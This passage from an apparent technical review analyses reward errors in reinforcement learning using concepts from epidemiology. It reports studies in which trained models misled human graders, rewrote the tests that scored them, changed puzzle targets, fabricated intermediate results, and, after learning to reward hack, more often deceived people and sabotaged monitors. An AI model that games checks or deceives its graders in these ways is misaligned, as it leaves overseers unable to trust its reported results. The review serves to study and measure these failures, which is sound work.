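Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive whenever the model produces both good and bad answers, so the sign of J decides the direction of training. Bad answers eventually disappear if J is above 0 and replace the good ones if it is below 0. If J is 0, the model drifts. When J is above 0, noise slows learning, but the model should eventually reach the same accuracy as with perfect rewards. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell depending on the sign of J, as predicted.

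Other experiments gave less consistent results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in such rewards. In one, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%, although J was 0.4. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if training has a fixed budget or penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. The type of error matters too. With J at 0.3 in both cases, the model in Rad and colleagues' experiments scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

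The errors in all these experiments were random, in that they didn't depend on anything the model wrote except whether its answer was right. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) also tested false positives that a model could learn to trigger. These could stall or ruin training even when they were rare at the start.

But a checker that accepts too much isn't always open to this kind of exploitation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with weak programming tests that let some wrong programs through. The tests still separated right from wrong on average, so J was above 0, and the share of false positives didn't grow in any of the three families studied. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems. A high false-positive rate makes a comparison between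 policies somewhat less accurate, but it reverses their order only if some policies get more of the false positives than others.

### Rewards on a scale

Many rewards are numbers on a scale rather than passes and failures, but the subtraction that Crayton uses for two groups still works. With the error defined as Y* − Y, any two policies satisfy

observed difference = true difference + difference in mean error.

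Random noise with the same mean under both policies doesn't change the gap between their average rewards. With pass-or-fail scoring, the gap shrinks because a checker can only underrate a success or overrate a failure, so the policy that succeeds more often has a lower mean error. In the example, the honest policy's mean error is −0.04. At the same error rates, the other policy's mean error would be +0.02, which would reduce the true gap of 0.30 to 0.24. Tampering raises the other policy's mean error to +0.34, so the observed gap becomes 0.30 − 0.38 = −0.08. The order of the policies reverses when the difference in mean error is larger than the true difference and has the opposite sign.

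Some instruments also compress the scale, so an increase of 1 in the true value raises the reading by less than 1. If the compression is the same for every policy, its slope has the same effect as J.

*Accelerometer measurement error in a randomized physical activity intervention trial* (Rogers, Midthune and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of slope and tested whether the error was differential. The trial randomly assigned breast cancer survivors to a three-month exercise programme or usual care. Participants wore accelerometers on their hips, and software used their movements to estimate the energy they spent on physical activity.

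Accelerometers misjudge energy use, so the researchers also took better measurements in a smaller group. These participants drank water labelled with rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen, and the researchers used urine samples to measure their total energy use over ten days. They measured energy use at rest separately, by testing the gases participants breathed. Subtracting this and an allowance for digestion from the total left a noisy but nearly unbiased measure of physical activity. The analysis included 290 participants, 82 of whom had the better measurements.

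The researchers modelled the accelerometer reading W as

W = α_0 + α_X X + terms for age and body mass index + personal error + random error,

where X is the true energy spent on activity. The slope α_X was 0.568 on the rescaled data, so the accelerometer picked up little more than half of any change. Ignoring this, the programme appeared to raise activity by 48 kilocalories a day after three months. The corrected estimate was 77. Noise had a further cost, since a trial relying on accelerometers would need about three times as many participants as one that could observe X directly. But the better measurement wasn't enough on its own. In the 82 people who had it, it varied so much from one occasion to the next that it showed no significant effect, and the researchers got a useful estimate only by combining it with the accelerometer data.

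That correction assumes that the error was nondifferential, which was uncertain because walking takes less energy as people get fitter. An accelerometer might therefore overestimate the energy used by the group that exercised more. The graph is A → fitness → Y*, and the error is differential only if both arrows exist. Rogers and colleagues tested each arrow. The programme improved fitness at six and twelve months, but fitness had no clear effect on the reading at a given level of true activity (p = 0.135). For body mass index, they found no clear evidence of either arrow. They then let the whole error model differ between the two groups, in case the cause was something they hadn't thought of, and it fitted no better than a shared model (p = 0.86).

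The paper's title says that the error "was nondifferential", which is stronger than these results support. Failing to find a difference with 82 well-measured people doesn't show that there was none, and the researchers mention the small sample and their indirect measure of fitness. They also warn that a programme designed to cause weight loss might produce differential error, because body mass affected the readings. The case for nondifferential error would be even weaker for a trained agent. The exercise programme was meant to make people more active, whereas reinforcement learning selects policies for their observed reward and so favours anything that raises the reading.

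### Exceptions to the rule about random error

Nondifferential error tends to weaken effects, which epidemiologists call bias toward the null. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Brown, Hunnicutt and colleagues, 2024) notes several exceptions. *Information bias*, a chapter from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, explains that the rule describes averages, so a single study can still exaggerate an effect by chance. With the equal error rates in the example and only 25 tasks per policy, the worse policy would appear better about 3% of the time.

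For rewards, the most important exception is probably that error rates vary with the task. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy to check (Se = Sp = 0.95), half are hard (Se = Sp = 0.55), and two policies, c and d, have different strengths.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check | Average |
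|---|---|---|---|
| Policy c, true success rate | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Policy d, true success rate | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Policy c, observed | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Policy d, observed | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Policy c is better overall but scores lower, although neither policy has affected the checker and J is above 0 for both kinds of task. This happens because the checker gives little credit for the work that policy c does best. In the graph, the task affects both the true outcome and the checker's error, which makes Y a collider on the path A → Y ← task → U_Y → Y*. Holding Y fixed opens this path, so the error in the pooled data is differential even though there is no arrow from A to U_Y. Comparing the policies separately on each kind of task solves the problem here, because the better policy scores higher within each kind. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the undeserved rewards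 were likewise concentrated on certain tasks, which could be predicted by examining the tests in advance.

J can also be below 0, which means the checker accepts failures more often than successes and reverses the order of the policies without any tampering. This is unlikely across a whole set of tasks but can easily happen on a single question. If the answer key is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts any mistake that matches the key. Gupta and Joshi describe a more drastic case in which researchers negated the grading criteria used in training, and the trained model's score fell from 23.4 to 2.9. When the criteria were only incomplete, performance declined gradually.

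Another exception helps the designer. If the specificity is perfect and the sensitivity is the same for both policies, then q_a = Se p_a and the ratio of the observed rates equals the ratio of the true ones. A checker that misses half of all successes but never passes a failure would give the two policies in the first example 0.35 and 0.20, which halves the gap but keeps the ratio at 1.75. Ratios matter less for training, which mostly uses differences between rewards, but perfect specificity also prevents any policy from scoring above its true success rate, however much it influences the sensitivity. This is a reason to worry more about false positives than false negatives. On one mathematics test, according to Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker produced no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, while a language-model checker produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives.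 J is about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the language model.

Errors in recording an exposure with more than two levels can reverse a trend, and they can also make a useless level look useful. Suppose coding agents do 100 jobs with no testing, 100 with light testing and 100 with heavy testing, and the success rates are 50%, 50% and 90%. If clerical mistakes cause 40 of the heavily tested jobs to be recorded as lightly tested, the success rate for light testing will appear to be 61%, even though light testing has no effect. This rarely matters when designers compare policies, because they can log the policies, but it could matter when they use an unreliable record of an agent's habits to learn which ones lead to success.

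### When the order can still be trusted

A comparison can still be useful when error is differential. VanderWeele and Hernán (2012), whose results Bulbulia summarises, used causal graphs with plus and minus signs on the arrows to study when mismeasured data still show the direction of an effect. As *Causal Diagrams* (2020) explains, an arrow gets a plus sign only if raising the first variable never shifts the second downward, whatever the values of the second variable's other causes. The sign of a path is the product of the signs on its arrows.

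If tampering can only help an agent's score, the side path A → U_Y → Y* is positive. A higher observed reward then doesn't show that the policy is better, since the increase could come from the side path alone. But if the tampering policy had scored 0.60 instead of 0.74, the designer could have concluded that it was truly worse than the honest policy, which scored 0.66, because without the help its score would have been no higher. This conclusion requires only that J is above 0 at the honest error rates and that tampering never makes the checker less likely to pass any piece of work.

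The opposite applies when the side path is negative. Suppose graders distrust a new policy and look harder for faults in its work, as the physicians did with patients on statins. If the new policy still scores higher than the old one, it really is better.

The signs are hard to justify. If a judge usually rewards flattery but sometimes penalizes it, the arrow has no sign and the designer can't infer anything from the order of the scores. Errors that share a cause add another path. For the coding agent that exaggerates in its reports, this path is positive, so the reports can't show that testing helps. But if the reports still show a lower success rate for tested jobs, and nothing else influences both testing and success, then testing must be doing some harm.

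## When does selecting or filtering feedback create bias?

Designers rarely use every output and rating they have. They keep the answers with the highest rewards, train on the ones users chose to rate, and discard episodes that look suspicious. Each of these can create bias even if every policy is scored the same way.

Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, trace many biases in medical studies to selection on a collider, a common effect of two variables. These two needn't be the exposure and the outcome themselves, since a cause of either can take its place. One of their examples is a study of whether a drug prevents AIDS in people with HIV. Suppose the drug does nothing. Some treated patients drop out because of side effects, and some patients with badly damaged immune systems drop out because they are too ill to attend, which gives the graph

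drug → dropout ← immune damage → AIDS

The investigators can analyse only the patients who stay. A treated patient who stayed despite the side effects probably had no second reason to leave, so the treated patients who remain have healthier immune systems on average than the untreated ones and develop AIDS less often. This makes the drug look protective even though it does nothing. Randomising the treatment wouldn't prevent this because patients drop out afterwards.

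### High rewards as a selected sample

Observed reward is also a collider, because both true quality and measurement error affect it (Y → Y* ← U, where U is the error Y* − Y). Even if quality and error are unrelated across all outputs, they are negatively associated among outputs with high rewards, because a poor output can get a high reward only if its error is large.

The normal distribution makes this easy to calculate. Let Y and U be independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

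E[Y | Y* = y] = y × Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Var(U)) = y/2.

An output with an observed reward of 3 therefore has an expected true value of 1.5 and an expected error of 1.5. If the error variance were only 0.25, the expected true value would be 2.4. With equal variances, the correlation between true value and error is 0 across all outputs but −0.71 among the tenth of outputs with the highest rewards.

The error here has the same distribution whatever the agent does, so this is a separate problem from differential error. A second measurement can help tell them apart. If the error is noise that changes each time, an output that scored 3 will score 1.5 on average when measured again, whereas a tampering agent's score will be just as inflated the second time. If an output gets the same error every time, as when a reward model always overrates a certain phrase, repeating the measurement doesn't help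 and the designer needs a different instrument.

Filtering also distorts comparisons between policies. Suppose policy a's outputs have a mean true value of 1 and policy b's a mean of 0, with the same variances as before. Among outputs that scored exactly 3, a's have an expected true value of 2 and b's only 1.5, because b's scores include more positive error on average. Comparing the rewards of these outputs would show no difference.

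A common way to use a reward model is to generate n answers and return the one with the highest reward. In the normal case, the expected values for that answer are as follows.

| Answers generated | Observed reward | True value | Error | True value with a perfect reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

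Generating more answers gives about 71% of the gain that a perfect reward would. But a designer who judges progress by the reward will think the improvement is twice as large as it is.

Designers filter training data in a similar way. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) compares two ways to build pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. In one, a reward model scored six answers to each prompt, and the researchers used the best and the worst. In the other, they picked two of the six at random and ranked them with the reward model. The random pairs gave better results in several cases.

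The normal model doesn't predict this. In that model, the reward ranks a random pair correctly 75% of the time and the best and worst of six correctly more than 90% of the time. Perhaps the errors at the extremes were worse than the model assumes, or the extreme pairs were worse for training for some reason unrelated to error.

### When errors have heavy tails

When errors are normally distributed, huge ones are so rare that a very high reward usually requires high quality as well. With heavy-tailed errors, a very high reward is most likely due to a single huge error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove results for keeping only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold t, as t increases without limit.

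Their negative result says that the expected true value of the outputs that pass returns to the average for all outputs, so extreme selection achieves nothing. It has four conditions:

- The error and the true value are independent.
- The true value has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, which roughly means that when two independent errors have a huge sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for it.
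- The true value has a much lighter tail than the error. Formally, t^p × P(Y > t) / P(U > t) goes to 0 for some p above 1.

For example, suppose the true value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the chance of an error above t falls as 1/t³. By a rough calculation, outputs with rewards above 30 have an expected true value of about 0.1. For rewards above 300, it is about 0.01.

The positive result also requires independence and a finite mean. If the true value has no upper limit and the error's tail thins so quickly that P(U > t + 1) / P(U > t) goes to 0 as t grows, the expected true value of the outputs that pass grows without limit. Normally distributed errors meet this tail condition. Neither theorem covers errors with exponential tails.

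Both theorems describe the limit of ever harder selection, but selection can do harm well before that. Suppose one output in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 10 to its reward. Choosing the highest-reward answer out of 10 gives an expected true value of 1.08, and choosing from 100 gives 1.61, but choosing from 1,000 gives 0.97. With 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one has triggered the bug, and such an answer nearly always wins. The positive theorem also covers this case, so much harder selection would eventually raise the expected true value again, but no designer would want to rely on that.

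Designers often try to limit the damage by penalising a policy for moving away from the model it started from. They usually measure this distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty may fail if rewards under the starting model are heavy-tailed, because some policies then combine an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the starting model but occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward. If the true value is light-tailed, the policy's average true value hardly changes. This result doesn't require the true value and the error in the reward to be independent.

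The reward models they tested didn't appear to have this problem. They generated 16,000 short texts with the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the rewards from the reward model Starling 7B-alpha were roughly normally distributed. The results for random strings of tokens (words or parts of words) were more ambiguous. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, but a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

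Independence is the more doubtful condition. Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice, and they suspect this is why other researchers have seen true quality fall under heavy optimisation even though reward models look light-tailed. In their counterexample, errors average zero at every level of quality and none are heavy-tailed, but only mediocre outputs have any error. As a result, almost every output that passes a very high threshold is mediocre.

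### Weighting the missing cases back in

The usual correction for selection bias is inverse probability weighting, which gives each remaining case a weight of one divided by its probability of remaining. Hernán and colleagues imagine four untreated women with similar ages and immune-cell counts, three of whom drop out of the HIV study. The fourth gets a weight of 4 and represents all four women.

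This works only if she resembles the women who left. The investigators must have recorded everything that independently predicts both dropping out and the outcome, and they can't check from the data whether they have. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of staying, because weighting can't make up for a group in which nobody stayed. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* adds that calculating the weights takes information about the people who left, which investigators often don't have.

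A hard cut-off on reward can't be corrected this way because outputs below it are never kept. But if designers keep one in twenty of the low-reward outputs at random, they can give each of those a weight of 20 and recover the average quality of the whole set. They know the selection probabilities exactly, so they don't need to worry about unrecorded causes of selection.

### Users who don't respond

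Many users never rate an answer. *CausalRM*, a method for learning rewards from everyday user feedback, addresses the problem that people tend to respond when they feel strongly. Whether someone responds then depends on the true outcome Y. If it also depends on the policy A, the response is a collider (A → response ← Y).

Suppose two chatbots each satisfy 60% of their users. For the first chatbot, 10% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. The second ends its answers with a warm thank-you, which doubles the response rate among satisfied users and has no effect on dissatisfied users. Satisfaction as measured by the ratings will be 33% for the first chatbot and 50% for the second.

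Weighting by each chatbot's overall response rate (18% and 24%) changes nothing, because all the ratings of the same chatbot get the same weight. The correct weights depend on whether the user was satisfied, which nobody knows for the users who stayed silent. The *Roadmap* states that weighting in its asthma study requires that whether an outcome is missing doesn't depend on the outcome itself, given the measured exposure and the chosen confounders. Here, whether a rating is missing does depend on the user's satisfaction. Weighting would work if silence depended only on things the designers had recorded, such as the type of task.

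Clicks and copies are more plentiful than ratings but harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats copying as the product of two yes-or-no variables, whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was inclined to act on it. People often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy casual conversation, however much they enjoy it, so an uncopied answer may be good or bad.

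The researchers took three datasets with known preferences and simulated which liked answers users would copy. The next table shows how much of the variation in true preferences each method explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every uncopied answer as disliked | 12% | 15% | 55% |
| Inverse probability weighting | 6% | 15% | 59% |
| ImplicitRM, the paper's own method | 31% | 52% | 79% |

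Weighting did little because it corrected for users' uneven inclination to copy but still counted uncopied answers as disliked. ImplicitRM jointly estimates whether a user liked an answer and whether they were inclined to copy. It divides each uncopied answer between three possibilities: a user who liked it but wasn't inclined to copy, a user who disliked it but would have copied a better one, and a user who disliked it and wouldn't have copied a better one either. Removing the first possibility lowered the result on PKU-SafeRLHF from 79% to 68%.

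Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if it divides the answers correctly, but the copying data aren't enough to guarantee that it does. If users copy a tenth of the answers of some kind, they may like all of them and copy one in ten, or like one in ten and copy all of those. Telling these cases apart requires a further assumption or other evidence. The method also assumes that nobody copies an answer they dislike.

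### Comparisons from an earlier policy

To train a reward model, designers commonly sample pairs of answers from an early version of a language model and ask people which answer is better. Training then changes the language model, so the reward model has to judge answers unlike those it learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more data from the early version won't solve this problem. Even with unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can't match human preferences perfectly everywhere converges on the best fit to the old answers, which generally isn't the best fit to the new ones.

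There is no collider here if designers sample the pairs without regard to quality. The problem is closer to what the *Roadmap* calls generalizability bias, in which a result differs between the people studied and the people of interest. The reward model may still be accurate for the earlier policy. By contrast, Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) point out in *Collider stratification bias II* that an estimate distorted by a collider isn't right for any population. If designers choose the pairs by their rewards, as with the best and worst of six, observed reward is a collider again.

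In theory, weighting suits this case well, because designers can calculate the probabilities instead of estimating them. The weight for a pair is the probability that the current policy would produce both answers, divided by the probability that the earlier policy would. Language models give every possible answer some probability, so no group is missing altogether.

The weights can be enormous. If the new policy makes each token in a 100-token answer 5% more likely, the ratio is about 130 for that answer and about 17,000 for a pair of such answers. A few pairs would then dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights, mainly by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns 17,000 into 1.01.

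Their method raised a small model's win rate on a summarising task from 63% to 74%, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges. But because the weights were so flat, much of the gain may have come from other changes. They also penalised the policy for moving away from its own most recent version instead of from the original model. In a single run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after they retrained the reward model once and 71.7% after they retrained it twice.

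*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a way to adapt the reward model without weights, by continually adjusting it to the current policy's answers, and reports faster training and better generalisation. Designers can also collect new comparisons, though this costs more. But data from another policy is sometimes more useful. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a lightly trained model learned more from a much stronger model's answers than from its own, though models already trained to follow instructions did better with their own.

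### Episodes dropped because a monitor flagged them

Suppose two coding agents both succeed on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and each does 50 of both kinds. The second agent uses unusual commands on hard tasks, so a monitor flags 40 of its hard episodes and the designers drop them. The first agent has no flags and a success rate of 60%. The second now appears to succeed on 48 of its remaining 60 tasks, or 80%. The flag is the collider, just as dropping out was in the HIV study:

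agent → flag ← difficulty → success

Weighting can correct this bias. Giving each of the second agent's ten remaining hard episodes a weight of 5 brings its success rate back to 60%. This works only if the designers recorded the difficulty of each task and, among hard tasks, the flag does not depend on success. It would also fail if the monitor had flagged all 50 hard episodes, because none would remain to be weighted.

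A monitor that works well also responds to tampering. The flag therefore depends on the error in the reward, and the dropped episodes differ from the rest in that error. Giving the remaining episodes more weight would replace tampered episodes with untampered ones, or with ones where the monitor missed the tampering.

Unlike a clinic that has lost track of its patients, designers can keep the flagged episodes. People can then grade a random sample of them without assuming anything about why the monitor flagged them. But if the monitor stops an episode halfway, there is no final result to grade. Hernán and colleagues have a similar worry about studies of Alzheimer's disease in which some patients die of other causes first. Weighting would describe a population in which nobody dies of anything else, and it is unclear what intervention could produce such a population. For an interrupted agent,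 weighting would describe how it performs when nobody stops it, which may not be what the designers want to know.

### Choosing at random among the top options

Another response is to select less aggressively. The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues analyses quantilisation, Jessica Taylor's idea of having an agent choose at random among the options with high observed rewards instead of taking the highest. The shower robot would look for many ways to get a high reward and pick one at random. If the reward is wrong only in the shower, the robot will probably end up doing something useful.

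The paper gives a bound on how much such an agent can lose. Rewards run from 0 to 1, there are N states, and at most q of them have corrupt rewards. The agent must be able to reach every state and remain there. High rewards must also be common, in the sense that for any threshold δ, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At least (1 − δ)N states then pass the threshold. In the worst case, all q corrupt states are among them and are worth nothing, so the expected true reward per step is at least

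δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which guarantees a reward of at least (1 − √(q/N))² per step. If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with an ideal agent. An ordinary reward maximiser can lose almost everything under the same conditions.

Everitt and colleagues also tested the idea in a small grid world with one corrupt tile, which appeared to give a reward of 1 but gave a true reward of 0. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, an ordinary learner got an average true reward of 0.01, while quantilising agents got between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good tile, the quantilising agents got between 0.05 and 0.38. Results varied widely between runs, as expected when an agent picks a tile at random and stays there.

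When errors are harmless, quantilisation does worse than choosing the output with the highest reward. In the normal example, a random choice from the top tenth of outputs has an expected true value of 1.24, compared with 2.29 for the best of 1,000. With the bug that adds 10 to one reward in 1,000, the expected true value is 1.23 for the random choice and 0.97 for the best of 1,000, although the best of 100 still does better than either.

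The assumptions are hard to meet outside small examples. Agents usually have to move between states to earn reward, and the paper's bound for that case can be much weaker. The general version of its agent would have to evaluate every fixed policy, which the paper calls unsuitable for practical use. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies would be simpler, but if many policies earn their reward from the same corrupt state, the agent will probably pick one of them. The guarantee also depends on corrupt options being rare, so it weakens as an agent finds more ways to tamper.

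## Does training on a measured reward make its errors depend on the agent?

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, including behaviour that a checker rewarded by mistake. The checker may therefore make more errors in favour of the trained agent than it did for the same agent before training. To test this, researchers need both the observed and the true results for each version of the agent. If the false-positive rate, the share of failures that the checker passes, changes after training, the error is differential.

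The error rate can rise in two ways. The trained agent may produce more outputs of a kind the checker would have misjudged from the start, or it may change the checker or the information the checker receives. Either will bias a comparison of policies. The test that separates gaming from tampering often works here too. If the answer still passes the original checker with the original task, the agent found a flaw that was already there.

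### Graders who became easier to fool

The most direct measurement comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they asked people to grade the work of two small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward imitates human judgements. One model chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. The graders were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes per program. They covered 250 questions from each task and didn't know which version of the model had produced the work. For the stories, the true outcome was the answer chosen by several people with no time limit. A program counted as correct if it passed all its tests, of which there were 34 on average.

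These graders never supplied the training reward. For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people who check programs by hand tend to try a few easy inputs.

| Training reward | False positives, before → after | All grading errors, before → after | Rise in approval |
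|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The false-positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

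The other two columns show which errors the graders made more often. Let a be the share of all answers that are wrong but approved, and r the share that are right but rejected. The overall error rate is a + r, and the approval rate is p + a − r, where p is the true success rate. Wen and colleagues found that p barely changed, so we can treat it as constant. The rise in a is then half the sum of the rises in error and approval, and the rise in r is half their difference. For programs, wrong approvals rose by about 14 points and wrong rejections hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, wrong approvals rose by about 11 points and wrong rejections by about 5, so the graders also got worse at recognising right answers.

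This is the persuaded grader (A → presentation → judgement → Y*). The graders spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence, and its wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the graders' own tests. The graders presumably had this weakness all along, and training changed how often the model's work exploited it.

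The researchers also trained the models on true correctness and repeated the grading with 160 of the questions. The false-positive rate rose much less, and correctness improved. This is the study's most useful control because it suggests that most of the rise came from what the reward measured rather than from training itself.

Researchers disagree seriously about whether ordinary RLHF does the same. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that major bugs in the training set-up may explain many of the findings. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they no longer found evidence for the original claim. In the story task, the code gave the model only the first few hundred tokens of passages that average about 5,000, and the reward model didn't see the passage at all. Without the passage, a reward model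 can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, so J is close to 0 and the model is rewarded mostly for style. The original researchers replied that people short of time can't check long passages either.

The critics didn't repeat the human grading. The measured false-positive rates still describe the two versions that the graders saw, but they are weak evidence about RLHF with a better-informed reward model. The programming result is better supported, although the code also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions in that task.

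*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model's responses before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. On a set of questions about political neutrality, weasel words increased by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Satisfaction and misleading language rose together, as one would expect if the model had learned to sway its grader. But these figures don't give an error rate, because a response with a few weasel words can still deserve a good rating.

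### Models that rewrite the test

Unlike persuasion, reward tampering interferes with the scoring system itself. Denison and colleagues investigated it in an early study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). According to Wen and colleagues, that study trained its model on deliberately flawed rewards that guided it towards known misbehaviour such as flattery, and gave it hidden reasoning to make it better at exploiting those rewards.

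Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) used coding environments closer to those companies use. According to Rogero's overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), learning to reward hack made models far more likely to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. So a model that learns to exploit one measurement may also undermine others, including those people use to check on it.

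A much smaller experiment is more informative about the size of the measurement error itself. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers and the target and another with a test that checks its answer, and it can edit both. The observed reward is 1 if the test passes after the model's edits. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle. It can therefore be calculated exactly with very little compute, which is rare in this literature.

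The researchers looked closely at two models that learned to cheat.

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Imitated another model's solutions, 1.2% of which cheated | None |
| Wrong answers that passed, as a share of all answers | 96.3% | 60.7% |
| How it cheated | Rewrote the test | Changed the target to a number it could reach |
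| Route | Altered code | Altered inputs |
| Highest possible specificity after training | 0.04 | 0.39 |

The last row follows from the second. If 96.3% of all answers are failures that pass the test, then at least 96.3% of failures pass, and specificity is at most 0.037. The 7B model had almost no such answers at the start of reinforcement learning, so the specificity of its test fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Unlike Wen and colleagues' graders, this checker itself changed, and in both cases restoring the original files removes the undeserved reward.

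Every model had permission to edit the files, so this flaw was the same for all of them. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the puzzle. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model already tries, and most of these models apparently didn't try tampering often enough to learn it.

After imitating solutions that included a few cheats, several models that had resisted tampering learned it within 100 training steps, though Llama-3.1-8B still didn't. The solutions came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes edited the test when it couldn't find an answer. Khalifa and colleagues kept every solution that passed, so selecting on the observed reward also kept the successful cheats. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions first and repeated the same reinforcement learning with the 7B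 model, its cheating stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of puzzles.

They also varied the share of cheats among the 2,000 examples. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters ended up cheating about 19% of the time when 5% of the examples were cheats, and roughly 45% to 52% of the time when 10% or 20% were. Because the total number of examples stayed the same, the difference must come from the share of cheats. Training on a corruptible reward can thus make the reward's errors depend on the agent, but whether it does depends heavily on what the agent learned beforehand.

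A similar design works on ordinary programming problems. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a leaky evaluator supplies the reward for 500 training steps and a strict one is used only for auditing. The study covers four models and holds back 163 problems for testing. It reports the pass rate under each evaluator, ρ_L for the leaky one and ρ_S for the strict one. If the strict evaluator is always right and the leaky one passes everything that it passes, the leaky evaluator's false-positive rate is

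(ρ_L − ρ_S) / (1 − ρ_S).

In a hypothetical example, a model passes 30% of problems under the leaky evaluator and 25% under the strict one before training. After training, it passes 90% under the leaky evaluator and 20% under the strict one. The false-positive rate has risen from 7% to 88%, but a designer who saw only the reward would think the model's success rate had tripled.

### Comparing models with different training

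Researchers outside the leading companies usually can't test a commercial model before and after reinforcement learning, so they compare finished models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. A grader that the models couldn't access recomputed the right answers from hidden data. Separately, a rule-based detector searched each run's log for six kinds of exploit, including tampering with the evaluation and fabricating intermediate results.

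The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training. Developers then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. On the same tasks with the same tools, V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, a gap much too large to be due to chance. But all of their later training differed, so Thaman treats the result as an association, not an isolated effect of reinforcement learning.

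The smaller figures are less certain. The confidence interval for V3 corresponds to about two exploits in 275 scored runs, but the paper reports nonzero rates for V3 in all four task families, which would require at least four. The classifier's accuracy is also uncertain at this scale. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no missed exploits, but a sample of 50 can't exclude a miss rate of around 6%, ten times V3's reported rate. Still, missed exploits could explain the gap between the two models only if the rules missed far more of V3's exploits than of R1-Zero's.

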